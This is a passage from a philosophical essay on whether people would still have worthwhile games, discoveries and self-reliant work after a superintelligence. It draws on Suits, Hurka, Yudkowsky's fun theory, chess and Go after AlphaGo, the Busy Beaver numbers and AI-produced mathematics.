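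Playing for love of the game adds a second kind of value. Hurka argues that if something is good, it is also good to love it for the property that makes it good. Somebody who accepts the rules because they make the game hard loves difficulty for itself. A professional who plays golf only for the money is still playing golf, but without this second value. In Suits's utopia nobody needs money, so all the players would be amateurs.

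Gwen Bradford develops a related view in *Achievement* (2015). She holds that an achievement consists of a difficult process and a product that the process competently causes. She measures difficulty by how intense the required effort is and how long it must last. Effort is valuable, in her view, because it exercises the will, which she counts alongside reason as a characteristic human capacity. An activity that demands enough of the person can therefore be a valuable achievement even if its product is worthless, though a worthwhile product adds to its value.

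Hurka's and Bradford's accounts both allow trivial goals, and neither makes an activity's value depend on whether a machine could do it more easily. They differ over people who find difficult things easy. A prodigy who plays a brilliant, complicated game of chess without trying has achieved a lot by Hurka's count of means and ends, but perhaps little by Bradford's measure of effort. If a superintelligence enhanced people's minds, they would have more reason to keep looking for harder games on Bradford's account than on Hurka's.

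John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of *Games and the Good*, argues that the main good internal to games is play, not achievement. *Games and the Good Life* defends a pluralist view that includes both. If Tasioulas is right, games still support the idea that people would have something worth doing, but they are a weaker substitute for high challenge, since people can enjoy games that aren't very difficult.

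### What a trivial goal leaves out

Hurka admits that games are in one respect a lesser good. Suppose one person frees a nation from oppression and another wins a high-level chess tournament, and the two tasks are equally complex and difficult. The liberator's activity does more good, but Hurka thinks it is also better in itself, because its goal is worth achieving. He says we should admire Tiger Woods or Garry Kasparov less than Nelson Mandela.

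Something would therefore be missing from Suits's utopia. Its inhabitants could play at farming or medicine and follow all the procedures of a real farmer or doctor. But if a button produced food and cured diseases, they would not be feeding or curing anyone who would otherwise go without.

A defender of the strong conclusion could use this as a reason to keep some diseases. Hurka replies by citing the philosopher G. E. Moore's observation that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain, even though such compassion is better than compassion for imaginary pain. Nobody would hurt people to preserve compassion. Likewise, a world without the good of curing people can still be better on balance than one with it. This agrees with Yudkowsky's advice about the cancer cure. But the loss is still real for a doctor who wanted to be of use, and the wish to make a needed contribution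 is a separate and harder problem for the weak conclusion.

### Artificial purpose

Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) uses the term "artificial purpose" for a goal that someone adopts in order to have something to do, as the carpenters in Suits's utopia do. A natural purpose is one that a person already has reason to pursue, such as finding food for hungry children. A superintelligence would remove many natural purposes, but Bostrom treats artificial ones as something people could still have. The goal can include the condition that the person reach it by their own efforts, so no machine could reach it for them. Bostrom also considers people using technology to make themselves strongly want to reach such a goal.

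An artificial purpose seems too easy to drop. A man who takes up marathon running to fill his time can stop when his knees hurt, but a mother in a famine can't decide that food no longer matters. If the man ran only to give himself a purpose, any easier pastime would do as well.

Suits tells a story about two generals, Ivan and Abdul, who can't take artificial restrictions seriously. They have retired to a town called Rien-à-faire, French for "nothing to do". They try sports and games, find the rules arbitrary and start to cheat, until a game of chess ends in an all-night fight. They conclude that a fight to the death is the only game without rules, then discover that even this has one, because they have agreed not to start before a certain hour. Abdul, who no longer has a purpose, idly thinks of suicide. Suits would call both men cheats, people who recognise the goals of a game but not its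 rules. Someone who refuses to take up carpentry because a machine could do it has much the same attitude.

Most players don't behave like this, largely because they can gain other reasons to pursue a purpose that began as artificial. The marathon runner may promise to run with his sister, join a club that depends on him to organise training, and come to care about beating a particular rival. He would then let somebody down by stopping. A superintelligence doesn't have to leave a problem unsolved for any of this to happen, though it might do harm by offering his sister a better running partner.

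The philosopher John Danaher is more enthusiastic about leaving natural purposes behind. His *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* argues that work is bad and that automation can hasten its end, so automating it is desirable. He thinks people should withdraw from work into a more personal world of games. His book *Automation and Utopia* (2019) develops this idea into a "virtual utopia". By "virtual" he means chiefly that the stakes are low, so a chess club or a football pitch would qualify, as would a computer simulation. Danaher claims that people there could still achieve things, practise a craft and become better people. According to Vector's review of the book, he also expects his utopia to preserve human agency, pluralism and stability, and to keep a meaningful connection to the non-virtual world.

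The first premise depends on how work is defined. Vector notes that Danaher's definition, activity that people do for pay or in the hope of pay, is unusual and that he expects it to be controversial. It counts both surgery and cleaning toilets for a wage as work, though by fun theory's standards it would be better to eliminate the cleaning and keep the surgery, if possible. The defence of games doesn't need this premise, however, because even someone who thinks surgery is wonderful work will need something to do when there are no more patients.

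### Synthetic work and lasting consequences

Yudkowsky is suspicious of this solution. He asks what a computer game is "except synthetic work", and whether it is wasteful to abolish work only to create an imitation of it. He grants that games are often less stressful and more engaging than jobs, but thinks they are artificial and isolating.

Suits's definition answers the complaint about waste well. A step is wasted if it adds nothing to what somebody wants, and people who want to play golf want to hit the ball. Yudkowsky should accept this, because he says that a long-run meaning of life calls for games that are fun to play and not just to win. In the University of Louisville interview *Discovering the Meaning of Life*, the philosopher Avery Kolers says that games have value only because people decide to play, but that they matter a lot during play and how well somebody plays isn't subjective.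 Isolation is a fair criticism of some computer games, but it hardly applies to a village cricket team.

Yudkowsky makes a better objection in his post on emotional involvement. Once a player finishes a video game and puts it away, the events in it have no long-term consequences. He says that even games that brought tears to his eyes moved him less than significantly helping one real person. He thinks a life spent playing one game after another, even difficult, novel and sensual ones, would be a series of disconnected episodes with weak passions. He would like people's emotions to be roughly proportional to the long-term effects of what those emotions are about.

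This objection applies to disconnected episodes, and games don't have to be disconnected. A chess player's defeat at twenty can change how she plays at forty, and she may gain a reputation and form lasting friendships and rivalries through the game. When a reader made a similar point, Yudkowsky granted that open-ended competition could have lasting consequences, but he doubted that games alone could sustain a life and suggested adding some science, art and politics.

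His objection does limit what a superintelligence may do. Yudkowsky's flawed utopias include lives in which somebody forcefully ensures that the consequences are equal. If a machine quietly repaired every lost friendship and arranged a consolation prize for every defeat, nothing that happened in a game would matter for long. To avoid this, the machine would have to stop controlling the results. It could still have cured every disease, as long as it let people lose a championship without making up for the loss.

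### Suits's own ending

Suits himself is the most awkward critic of the games utopia. At the end of *The Grasshopper*, he imagines that its inhabitants decide a life of mere games is "scarcely worth living". They delude themselves that houses made by people are more valuable than houses made by computers, persuade others, and eventually pass laws against using the computers. Everyone comes to believe that carpentry and science are vital, and people go back to playing games only between serious activities.

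Research Outreach describes this as a choice between oblivion and delusion. Either people see that all their striving is empty and no longer want to live, or they hide that emptiness from themselves. Mitchell instead reads the ending as an invitation to consider how societies came to value work and play as they do, and how those values might change.

If Hurka is right, Suits's utopians are making a mistake. Their carpentry was just as complex and difficult after they recognised it as a game as it was before. They had never had the good of housing somebody who needed a house, and they are right to miss it, but it doesn't follow that they had nothing. Still, a well-meaning superintelligence couldn't simply dismiss their reaction, because if most people reacted this way, their lives would go badly even if the reaction rested on a mistake.

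Their remedy also involves less self-deception than it seems to. Once the law forbids computers to build houses, people have to build them by hand or go without shelter. Carpentry becomes a real necessity for the carpenter, although society created that necessity and could end it by repealing the law. This is the strong conclusion in practice, because a solution exists and nobody is allowed to use it. Everyone who would have preferred a cheap, dry house to one that gives carpenters meaningful work is worse off.

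Suits returned to the problem in a sequel, which Routledge published in 2023, sixteen years after his death. According to Sailors (2023), in *Grasshoppers in the House*, he considers a utopia in which people keep working because they love it. He argues that they would be playing games without knowing it, and lists six ways this can happen, such as not knowing what a game is or failing to draw the obvious inference. He calls these activities "occupational methadone", because they wean people from a life of work onto a life of play. The book ends with the Ants begging the Grasshoppers for something to do. The Grasshoppers invite them in to play. Those who adapt live happily, while those who can't adapt stay outside and die.

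This is a large concession, because the weak conclusion is that every person must have some worthwhile activity, and in Suits's final picture games are not worthwhile for one group of people. He doesn't say how large the group would be. Calling the Ants' work a game wouldn't help them either, since they want the result to matter.

### Chess and Go after the machines

Chess and Go are the closest thing to a real test. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, then the world chess champion, in a match. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players of his generation, four games to one. Today a free program on an ordinary phone plays chess better than any human.

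People kept playing chess after computers became better at it. Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced its hundred-millionth member in December 2022 and had passed 200 million by 2025. These are registered accounts, not active players, and much of the growth came from the pandemic, online streaming and the television series *The Queen's Gambit*. The figures therefore can't show that strong programs made chess more popular. But they are strong evidence against the idea that a game loses its appeal once a machine has mastered it, since most of these people joined when computers were already known to be better.

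Go is a less encouraging example than chess, because it has had no comparable online boom since AlphaGo. Professional Go has continued, and programs have changed how professionals train and which moves they choose. In Japan, the number of players had been falling for decades before AlphaGo, so the game's later troubles there are weak evidence about the effect of machines.

Chess players protected their game with rules. The laws of the International Chess Federation forbid players to use any source of information or advice during a game, and a player found with a phone at the board can lose the game. Chess websites look for suspiciously machine-like moves and close cheaters' accounts. Go has similar rules, and in 2020 the Korea Baduk Association suspended a young professional for a year for using a program in an online match. These are constitutive rules in Suits's sense, because they forbid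 the most efficient means of finding a good move. They extend the old rule against taking advice from other people during a game.

The International Correspondence Chess Federation, whose players take days over a move, lets them consult chess programs. Some people enjoy this kind of research, but winning is very hard, and nearly every game at the top level now ends in a draw. *31 Laws of Fun* recommends either keeping vastly superior minds off the human playing field or changing people so that they don't mind being unnecessary. Over-the-board chess takes the first approach by banning programs during games, and this works even though everybody can use them as soon as the game is over.

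The law against computer-built houses can be compared with the rules of chess. Chess authorities forbid players to get help during a game, but anyone else may run chess programs, and spectators at a championship usually do so while they watch. Players therefore need the machine not to play their games for them, but it can still be capable of playing chess.

### Lee Sedol

Lee retired in November 2019. He told Yonhap, a South Korean news agency, that even if he became the number one player, there was an entity that could not be defeated. In a 2024 interview with the *New York Times*, he said that losing to AI had felt like his world collapsing and he could no longer enjoy the game. He had other reasons for retiring, including a long dispute with the Korea Baduk Association, but there is no good reason to doubt the one he stressed.

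AlphaGo took away none of the things that make a race worthwhile. Lee's human opponents were as difficult as ever, he could still lose to them, nobody fixed the results, and he chose his own moves. But he lost the possibility that the best human player would be the best player of all. No rule against assistance could restore that, because the machine removed it just by being stronger. To preserve it, for Lee at least, somebody would have had to leave Go unsolved or keep their mastery of it secret.

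This is evidence for the extra premise that the strong conclusion needs, that a hard task is worthwhile only as long as no machine can do it, but it concerns very few people. Other leading professionals carried on and used the programs to improve. Only one person at a time can be the best in the world at Go, so being the best can't be necessary for a good life. Thousands of people were already better than an ordinary club player before 2016, and now some software is too. She may still have lost a little, if part of the game's charm was that its champions were exploring territory that nobody understood better.

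### Games that were always games

Chess and Go show that a task can stay difficult, absorbing and socially important after machines have surpassed everyone at it. But they are unusually favourable cases, because winning never met a practical need and players had cared about it for centuries before computers could play. A doctor whose patients no longer need her is in a very different position from a chess player who loses to a computer, because she became a doctor to cure patients.

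A better comparison would be with tasks that were once necessary and then became games, such as archery, sailing and riding. Some people take these very seriously, but they are a minority, and the rest moved on to other things that needed doing. After a superintelligence, there might be nothing else that needs doing.

Today's players also have lives outside the game. Most people on a chess website have a job or an exam to go back to, and part of the pleasure may be that nothing depends on them for half an hour. Professionals earn their living from chess, so their artificial purpose of winning also serves a natural one. We therefore can't infer from the success of chess as a rest from necessity how well it would work if nothing needed doing.

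## Complex novelty and whether discovery needs open problems

Chess can hold a person's interest for decades, but someone who lived for ten thousand years might learn everything it had to teach. Yudkowsky takes up this worry in *Complex Novelty*, a post from December 2008 that opens with a passage from Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer, a human mind running on a computer, has contributed to group theory, written over three hundred comic operas and studied the brain for sixty-seven years. He has now carved 162,329 table legs and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching two hundred thousand, because he has modified himself to find the work enthralling.

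Yudkowsky finds this horrifying. He might carve one table leg if he learned something from it that wasn't obvious, but Peer learns nothing from the latest leg that he didn't learn from the others. One reader pointed out that software picks Peer's hobbies at random, so Egan may not have meant that Peer had run out of better ones. Whether people would eventually run out is still a fair question.

### How learning uses up novelty

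Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Someone who solves their first cube discovers general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone. A second cube may still be difficult, but those ideas are no longer new, and the solver probably wouldn't learn anything as fundamental even from a four-dimensional cube. He says that learning is fun but uses up fun. In *In Praise of Boredom*, a later post in the series, he counts something as novel if it has a learnable element that earlier insights don't cover. By this standard, painting each table leg a different colour wouldn't count as novelty for Peer.

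Yudkowsky thinks people enjoy problems that lie between the trivial and the impossible, and that as a mind improves, some problems become too easy while others come within reach. A chimpanzee can spend its life on tasks that would bore a human, but it can't understand a Rubik's Cube. So although clever people learn faster and get more general lessons from each problem, they don't necessarily run out of fun sooner.

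One can put this in terms of two quantities, though Yudkowsky doesn't. Suppose a mind of size *N* has *L*(*N*) different lessons within its reach and learns them at a rate of *r*(*N*) per year. It will run out of lessons after

*T*(*N*) = *L*(*N*) / *r*(*N*) years.

Yudkowsky argues that *L* is enormous. The number of problems a mind can represent grows as 2 to the power *N*, and he thinks that even if the enjoyable ones grew only as *N*², there would be far more than anyone could finish. He says much less about *r*. If enjoyable problems grow as *N*² and the rate of learning grows in proportion to *N*, then *T* also grows in proportion to *N*, and becoming smarter postpones boredom. If the rate of learning instead grew as *N*³, becoming smarter would bring boredom closer. Humans learn much faster than chimpanzees and still seem to have more left to enjoy, which is mildly reassuring.

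A mind that never grew would have only a fixed set of lessons to learn, and would have trouble storing them. Yudkowsky doubts that one human brain could hold every distinct lesson in human history without being overwhelmed by unrelated memories. He therefore suspects that people in a better world would need to grow more intelligent at some minimum rate to make sense of their experiences. *31 Laws of Fun* adds an upper limit, since people also need time to get used to their new intelligence. They would have to leave each level of intelligence after exploring only a tiny part of it, and Yudkowsky thinks such a life would need no more tragedy than that.

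None of this requires a superintelligence to leave problems unsolved, because whether a lesson is new depends on what the learner already knows. But people could still run out of lessons if the supply were finite. Yudkowsky imagines them collecting all the deep insights, then the shallow ones, until the only thing left to enjoy is learning the product of 845 and 109. He uses the Busy Beaver numbers to argue that this won't happen.

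### The Busy Beaver numbers

A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer. It reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one cell at a time. A fixed table of rules determines what it writes, which way it moves and which of its *n* internal states it enters next. Here the only symbols are 0 and 1, and every cell starts as 0. Some machines eventually halt and others run forever. The Busy Beaver number *S*(*n*) is the largest number of steps taken by any *n*-state machine that halts.

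| States | *S*(*n*) | Who proved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Tibor Radó, who introduced the problem in 1962 |
| 2 | 6 | Radó |
| 3 | 21 | Radó and Shen Lin |
| 4 | 107 | Allen Brady, in a proof published in 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | The bbchallenge Collaboration, in 2024 |
| 6 | More than 2↑↑↑5 | Nobody yet |

The lower bound for six states is a tower of powers, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on. The number of twos in this tower equals the value of another tower, which has 65,536 twos.

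No program can compute *S*(*n*) for every *n*, although a program can print any particular value, such as 107. If one program could compute them all, we could tell whether any machine halts by computing *S*(*n*) for a machine of that size and running the machine for that many steps. If it were still running after that, it would never stop. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether any given machine halts.

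Yudkowsky observes that the function grows faster than anything one can compactly specify, which suggests to him that larger machines keep showing new and interesting kinds of behaviour. A slightly different argument makes part of this rigorous. Suppose a finite list of insights, each written as a method a computer could apply, were enough to determine whether any given machine halts. A program that applied every method on the list could then compute *S*(*n*) for all *n*, which is impossible. So no finite list is enough, and there will always be more to learn.

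But the argument doesn't show that the remaining lessons are deep. Each might be a minor detail about one machine, of little general interest. Yudkowsky himself calls the argument "not conclusive" but "at least suggestive".

The proof of the fifth value gives some idea of what these lessons are like. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how the collaboration obtained it with Coq, software that checks every step of a proof. In 1989, two researchers had found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, but nobody could rule out another that runs longer before halting. By leaving out redundant machines, the collaboration reduced nearly 17 trillion candidates to 181,385,789, then determined whether each one halts. General methods settled whole families of machines at once, and only 13 machines needed individual proofs that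 they never halt. One of them starts to repeat itself only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, and another counts in a number system based on the Fibonacci sequence.

So nearly all the machines were table legs, in Yudkowsky's sense, and a few were surprising. One of his readers asked what use it would be to find the 254th Busy Beaver number, and another compared an eternity of proving useless theorems to the punishment of Sisyphus. Yudkowsky partly anticipates these objections by granting that nobody would want to spend eternity on slightly larger Turing machines. He says he is only asking how much novelty there is, which is one of several dimensions of fun.

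Some of the machines also encode famous problems. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine can check the even numbers in turn and halt only if it finds a counterexample. Finding *S*(25) is therefore at least as hard as settling Goldbach's conjecture.

### Problems that a superintelligence can't solve

No program can compute every Busy Beaver number, so a superintelligence that runs as a program will always leave an endless supply of problems unsolved, even if it never holds back. It may still have to leave other problems unsolved, because people need open problems that they could solve themselves and would want to.

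Let *A* be the set of problems that the AI can solve, *H* the set that humans can solve and *I* the set that interests humans. Someone who hopes to solve a problem that is beyond the machine needs one from

(*H* ∩ *I*) \ *A*,

which contains the problems that people can solve and care about but the AI can't solve. The Busy Beaver argument proves only that some problems lie outside *A*. They could all lie outside *H* too.

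In fact they probably would. If a computer can simulate a human mathematician, then a sufficiently powerful AI can solve whatever she can solve, if only by simulating her. *H* then lies entirely inside *A*, and the set she needs is empty. For example, one of the 748-state machines searches for a contradiction in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms of mathematics, and halts if it finds one. By a theorem of Kurt Gödel's, these axioms can't establish the value of *S*(748) if they are consistent. A superintelligence would need new axioms to find it, and it is hard to see why a human would succeed where the AI had failed.

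One way humans could still make discoveries is by solving problems a superintelligence hasn't got round to. Mathematics has infinitely many problems, and the superintelligence will have solved only finitely many by any given date. People could therefore be first to some results without it deliberately leaving problems unsolved for them. But if it starts with the most important problems, the remaining ones may not be worth much. One commenter on *Complex Novelty* wrote that solving another random, irrelevant mathematical problem seems no better than turning another table leg.

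The other is that *H* can grow, and people are bad at guessing its limit. Radó wrote in 1963 that the situation for four states seemed "entirely hopeless". Brady solved that case, and predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the value for five states. Blanchard and colleagues report that most of the people who proved him wrong had no academic affiliation, and that a majority seem to have been under thirty. People with better tools or better brains might go much further, but a superintelligence could presumably improve too, so this doesn't guarantee they would ever get ahead of it.

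Someone who only wants to learn is in a much better position. If *K* is what she already knows, she needs a problem from (*H* ∩ *I*) \ *K*, which doesn't depend on *A*. Even if the machine had solved everything within human reach, she would still have plenty to discover for herself.

### New to a person and new to the world

In *Joy in Discovery*, a post from earlier in 2008, Yudkowsky asks whether personal discoveries of this kind are good enough. He tells a story about a physicist who was among the first to work out that stars burn by fusion. When the physicist's girlfriend remarked on how beautiful the stars were, he replied that he was the only man in the world who knew why they shone. (Readers knew versions about different physicists, so it may never have happened.) Yudkowsky doesn't mind the physicist's euphoria, but it bothers him that the feeling depends on nobody else knowing. He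 asks why a discovery should be worth less because someone already has the answer.

He considers several explanations. The kindest is that people rarely struggle for months with a question whose answer they could look up, so only original discoverers get the pleasure of finally seeing how everything fits together. They also understand the answer more deeply than anyone who was simply told it could. A less flattering explanation is that people value knowledge more when it was hard to get. The least flattering is that people want to be first for the status, just as they might want a bigger house than their neighbours.

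If the joy of discovery depends on being first, only one person in each civilisation can have it for any given truth, and Isaac Newton would have used up a large share of all the fun that physics could ever provide. Yudkowsky rejects this conclusion. He thinks standard physics implies that the universe is infinite, in which case somebody somewhere already knows the answer to any answerable question. If being first mattered, nobody could enjoy discovering anything, which he regards as absurd. He concludes that anything you don't understand is a mystery to you, even if your neighbour understands it.

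This argument proves less than he wants. One commenter replied that a neighbour who knows the answer can tell you, whereas an alien in an unreachable galaxy can't. Newton's discovery changed what people on Earth could do, even if aliens had made it first. A superintelligence is much more like the neighbour. Someone can consistently be untroubled by the aliens and still feel that she has contributed nothing when she proves a theorem the machine has already published.

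Yudkowsky accepts part of this. He says the joy of telling your civilisation something it doesn't know is available only once per discovery, like a Nobel Prize, and that the prospect of it may keep people working on one problem for years. He advises against relying on it for all one's fun.

Two different goods are therefore involved, and they ask different things of a machine:

- A discovery is new to a person if she didn't know it before. This requires at most that the machine withhold the answer from her, and often only that she not look it up.
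- A discovery is new to the world if nobody knew it, machines included. This requires an open problem.

Keeping a solution secret can't fully substitute for leaving the problem open. Suppose the machine has a proof and keeps it secret until a mathematician finds her own. She will believe she is first, and the public will learn the theorem from her. But if she finds out about the secret proof, she may feel that she contributed something only because the machine withheld it, like a child who discovers that her parents let her win a game.

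*31 Laws of Fun* advises caution about telling people truths and cites *Joy in Discovery* in support. That post explains what a person can lose by being told, but it doesn't support a general policy of secrecy. Yudkowsky recommends that people stop worrying about what others know, and anyone who manages this doesn't need a superintelligence to keep secrets from them.

One reader of *Complex Novelty* argued that future technology would destroy this distinction. If people could copy insights directly from one brain to another, copying would take no true effort, and learning the old way would bring no true victory because the learner would be pretending that copying wasn't possible. A discovery would then be fun only if it was new to everybody, and there might not be enough natural problems for everyone. This is a good argument for the strong conclusion, and it removes one of Yudkowsky's reasons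 for discovering things oneself, since the copy would presumably include the deep understanding.

But the argument relies on the claim that declining an easier method is a kind of pretence. A climber who walks up a mountain isn't pretending that helicopters don't exist. The shortage of problems also counts against making originality a condition of a good life, since most people have never been the first to discover anything important, even without a superintelligence solving problems before them.

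### Answers that stay open to inspection

Some people would object strongly to a machine that withheld answers for their benefit. In *Local Ordinances of Fun*, Alicorn (2012) identified which of Yudkowsky's laws would make her miserable. If someone else knows an answer and nothing she does will get them to tell her, she wrote, her ignorance becomes "something of a fake problem". She compared artificial difficulty to busywork at school. She planned to make her own butter one day, but was glad she didn't have to every time she wanted scrambled eggs.

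She wants answers to be available, but she doesn't want to know everything in advance. In the comments, she said she was fairly comfortable finding unexpected blueberries at a market because she was free to inspect the market. She could also enjoy a novel in the usual order as long as she could look up the ending at any time, though she often didn't. Once, when a friend wouldn't answer a question about the plot of a television show they were watching, she stopped it and left the room to check Wikipedia.

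Several readers sympathised. TheOtherDave compared leaving people ignorant so they would appreciate knowledge to leaving them ill so they would appreciate health. He didn't want to know in advance everything he would experience in the next month, but he would also dislike knowing that an accurate prediction existed in a file he wasn't allowed to open. Richard Kennaway said the real world already contained enough surprises and he didn't want a superior being to arrange more for him, as if he were its pet cat.

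RolfAndreassen defended Yudkowsky, replying that a utopia doesn't have to give people everything they want. This is true, but as somebody answered, it should then give them something better, and a person forced to solve a problem that doesn't interest her may only get annoyed. Vladimir Nesov objected that Yudkowsky had never meant the laws as rules for an AI to enforce. In his view, they train readers to notice what is wrong with proposed utopias, and programming such a list into a machine would be a mistake. Nesov defends Yudkowsky well, but he also concedes Alicorn's main point, that a machine shouldn't impose these rules on everyone.

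As a compromise, a commenter called Bugmaster suggested that people should be able to limit their own abilities temporarily, but that nobody should impose the limits on them. Alicorn accepted this. The mathematician could ask the machine not to show her the proof, while Alicorn could read it whenever she liked. But people give in. A reader of *Joy in Discovery* said he could no longer enjoy computer adventure games because he looked up the solution whenever he became frustrated. He might want a lock that he couldn't open immediately, but even then the machine would need to withhold the answer only from him, and only because he had asked it to.

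### What Go players learned from AlphaGo

Go provides some evidence about whether people still find new things once a machine outperforms them. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared each move with the one KataGo, a superhuman Go program, would have chosen. A move's quality score was 100 minus the difference in win probability between the two moves, in percentage points, so a move that gave a 52% chance of winning when KataGo's would have given 55% scored 97.

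The researchers also identified when each game's sequence of moves first differed from every earlier game in the records. They looked only at the first 60 moves, where players seemed to learn most from AI. The quality of play changed comparatively little for 66 years, then rose sharply after the AI programs arrived in 2016 and 2017. Players also began to leave familiar sequences earlier.

A regression that controlled for the player and the move number shows how the two changes were related. Before AI, new moves scored about 0.61 points lower than familiar ones. Afterwards, familiar moves improved by about 0.60 points and new ones by about 1.11, which reduced the gap to about 0.09 and made new moves almost as good as familiar ones on average.

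Shin and colleagues tested whether the players had simply memorised the programs' moves. They excluded the roughly 40% of moves that matched the program's choice, and still found the improvement in the rest. They found it in moves 21 to 50, where players could hardly have memorised replies because 99% of games have left all recorded sequences by move 21. Play also improved in replies to moves the program wouldn't have chosen. When the researchers added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the records, as if those moves had been played first, the rise in novelty hardly changed.

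These tests make pure memorisation unlikely. The researchers acknowledge that they don't prove AI caused the improvement by encouraging novelty. A new sequence also isn't necessarily a discovery, since a new move can be a bad one. But the results count against the idea that there is nothing left to discover once a machine has mastered a subject. Lee Sedol said after losing to AlphaGo that he needed to study Go more, though he retired three years later.

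The disruption from superhuman Go programs may have been modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of recorded games, according to *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026), a review of research on people and AI creating things together. The variety of openings had peaked in the early 1980s and was declining before AlphaGo. A short-lived disruption is roughly what *Complex Novelty* would predict, since the programs' lessons stopped being new once professionals had learned them.

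They may have kept some of the benefit. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures how strongly parts of the board depend on one another. Since the arrival of AI, professionals have sustained more tightly connected positions than earlier players did, approaching the programs' level. A machine that shares its answers can therefore enlarge *H* by bringing harder problems within human reach. If AlphaGo's developers had kept its games secret to preserve the mystery of Go, professionals would have missed several years of interesting lessons.

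### Mathematics in 2026

Go players lose little if a program found a good move before they did, because they can still use the move to beat each other. Mathematicians care much more about being first, and machines are now competing with them. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. OpenAI cautioned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

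If the results hold up, nobody can now be the first to prove them. But mathematicians have 722 results to understand, check and build on, and nearly all of them will be new to nearly everybody. Whether mathematicians are better off depends on what they want from their subject.

An open problem can bring people together, as the search for the fifth Busy Beaver number did. The computer scientist Tristan Stérin set up a website for it in 2022, and hundreds of people, most of whom never met, joined in over the next two years. They could see how many machines remained undecided, and Blanchard and colleagues think that watching the number fall clearly encouraged them. The value has no obvious practical use, so nobody was suffering for lack of a proof. If an AI had published one in 2021, this community would probably never have formed.

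This is about the best example anyone could give for the strong conclusion. A well-meaning superintelligence might reasonably have left the problem alone if the volunteers had asked it to. But they would have been asking for only one problem, for a few years, with almost no harm to anyone else, and that is far from showing that a good life requires such problems. They also shared every result publicly as they went, so the work suited people who enjoyed contributing to a discovery without making all of it themselves.

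Mathematicians have left a field because one colleague was solving its problems so quickly. William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, described this in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994). As a young man, he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a few years, other mathematicians were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it because they thought he was using up its open problems. Thurston believed that many interesting and approachable questions remained.

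Thurston had assumed that people wanted answers, but he came to think that they wanted personal understanding even more, and that they also needed credit for proving theorems. These are very close to the two goods that Yudkowsky distinguishes. A superintelligence could take most of the credit just by working quickly, but it would damage understanding only if it explained itself badly, as Thurston thought he had in his papers on foliations, which were too hard for outsiders to learn from. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his way of thinking, and other people joined him and proved theorems of their own.

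Open problems were therefore not enough to keep mathematicians interested in foliations. They also needed a way to learn the subject and some hope that their work would matter. A superintelligence could teach them patiently, but it would have much more trouble giving them that hope, because a mathematician may doubt that anyone needed her to find a result the machine could have produced in a minute.

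## Living by one's own strength and help that makes effort irrelevant

Few people understand how their telephone or their painkillers work, and a superintelligence would presumably surround them with much stranger things. Yudkowsky counts this lack of understanding as a loss. In *Living By Your Own Strength*, posted on 22 December 2008, he compares modern people with hunter-gatherers, who strung their own bows, wove their own baskets and whittled their own flutes. According to a wiki summary in LessWrong's rerun of the post, people are alienated from the environment that evolution fitted them for, partly because they use so many tools that they don't understand and couldn't make.

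*31 Laws of Fun* complains that fictional utopias tend to give people more and more buttons whose effects are harder and harder to understand. It therefore advises that people should understand how to build their tools, grow stronger over time, and seem more formidable than the people of our own world.

Understanding how to build a tool takes much less work than building it. A cyclist who could put a bicycle together meets the standard even if hers came from a factory. But people probably meet it less often than they think. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain step by step how the devices worked. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain.

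A superintelligence could satisfy this demand by explaining its inventions. If it invents a better battery, it can publish the design and a course that teaches people to make one. But explanation wouldn't work for inventions that no human mind could grasp. By Yudkowsky's own standard for the cancer cure, nobody should refuse a treatment because they can't understand how it works, so he can't mean that such inventions must not exist. He seems to be talking about everyday tools, and people could keep using ones they can understand at home while hospitals used the others.

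The demand for growth is even easier to reconcile with a machine that has solved everything. It requires that a person be able to do more at sixty than at thirty, and more again at six hundred, regardless of how much the machine can do.

### The objection from specialisation

Nobody today can make everything they use. In *The Toaster Project* (2011), the designer Thomas Thwaites describes spending about nine months trying to make a cheap electric toaster from raw materials, smelting the iron himself. When he plugged the toaster into the mains, it worked for a few seconds and then melted.

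One reader of the rerun argued that a team of specialists will solve a mysterious crime much faster than a lone detective. He asked whether people would really want to make their own tools if they could buy perfectly made ones and get on with their lives. Another doubted that people in early societies lived entirely by their own strength, since those societies also divided labour among men, women, children and slaves. A hunter might eat roots that somebody else had dug up.

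Yudkowsky's post accepts much of this. The wiki summary calls specialisation critical to our current civilisation and says only that the future needn't continue the trend. People specialise to stay alive efficiently, but with power to spare, they could instead treat life as "a road to internalizing new strengths".

Economics supports him here. A baker who takes a week off to make herself a pair of shoes gives up several hundred loaves, which she could have traded for much better shoes. If machines bake all the bread anyone wants, she gives up only her time, and she has plenty of that in a world without ageing. If a superintelligence solved the problem of production, people would therefore give up less to live by their own strength.

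But some people don't want to make shoes at all. Alicorn, the LessWrong writer who objected to several of the laws, is good at some things and likes to use tools to do them. She doesn't want to spend fifty years eating insects in an imitation savannah while she works out how to fire clay and make a cooking pot. If she had to whittle her own flute, she wrote, she would have to become phenomenally bored before she ever played one again. A friend found the idea more attractive because she thought feeling unskilled was the biggest negative factor in many people's lives. Alicorn didn't want to stop anyone else from living this way, but she objected to enforcing it.

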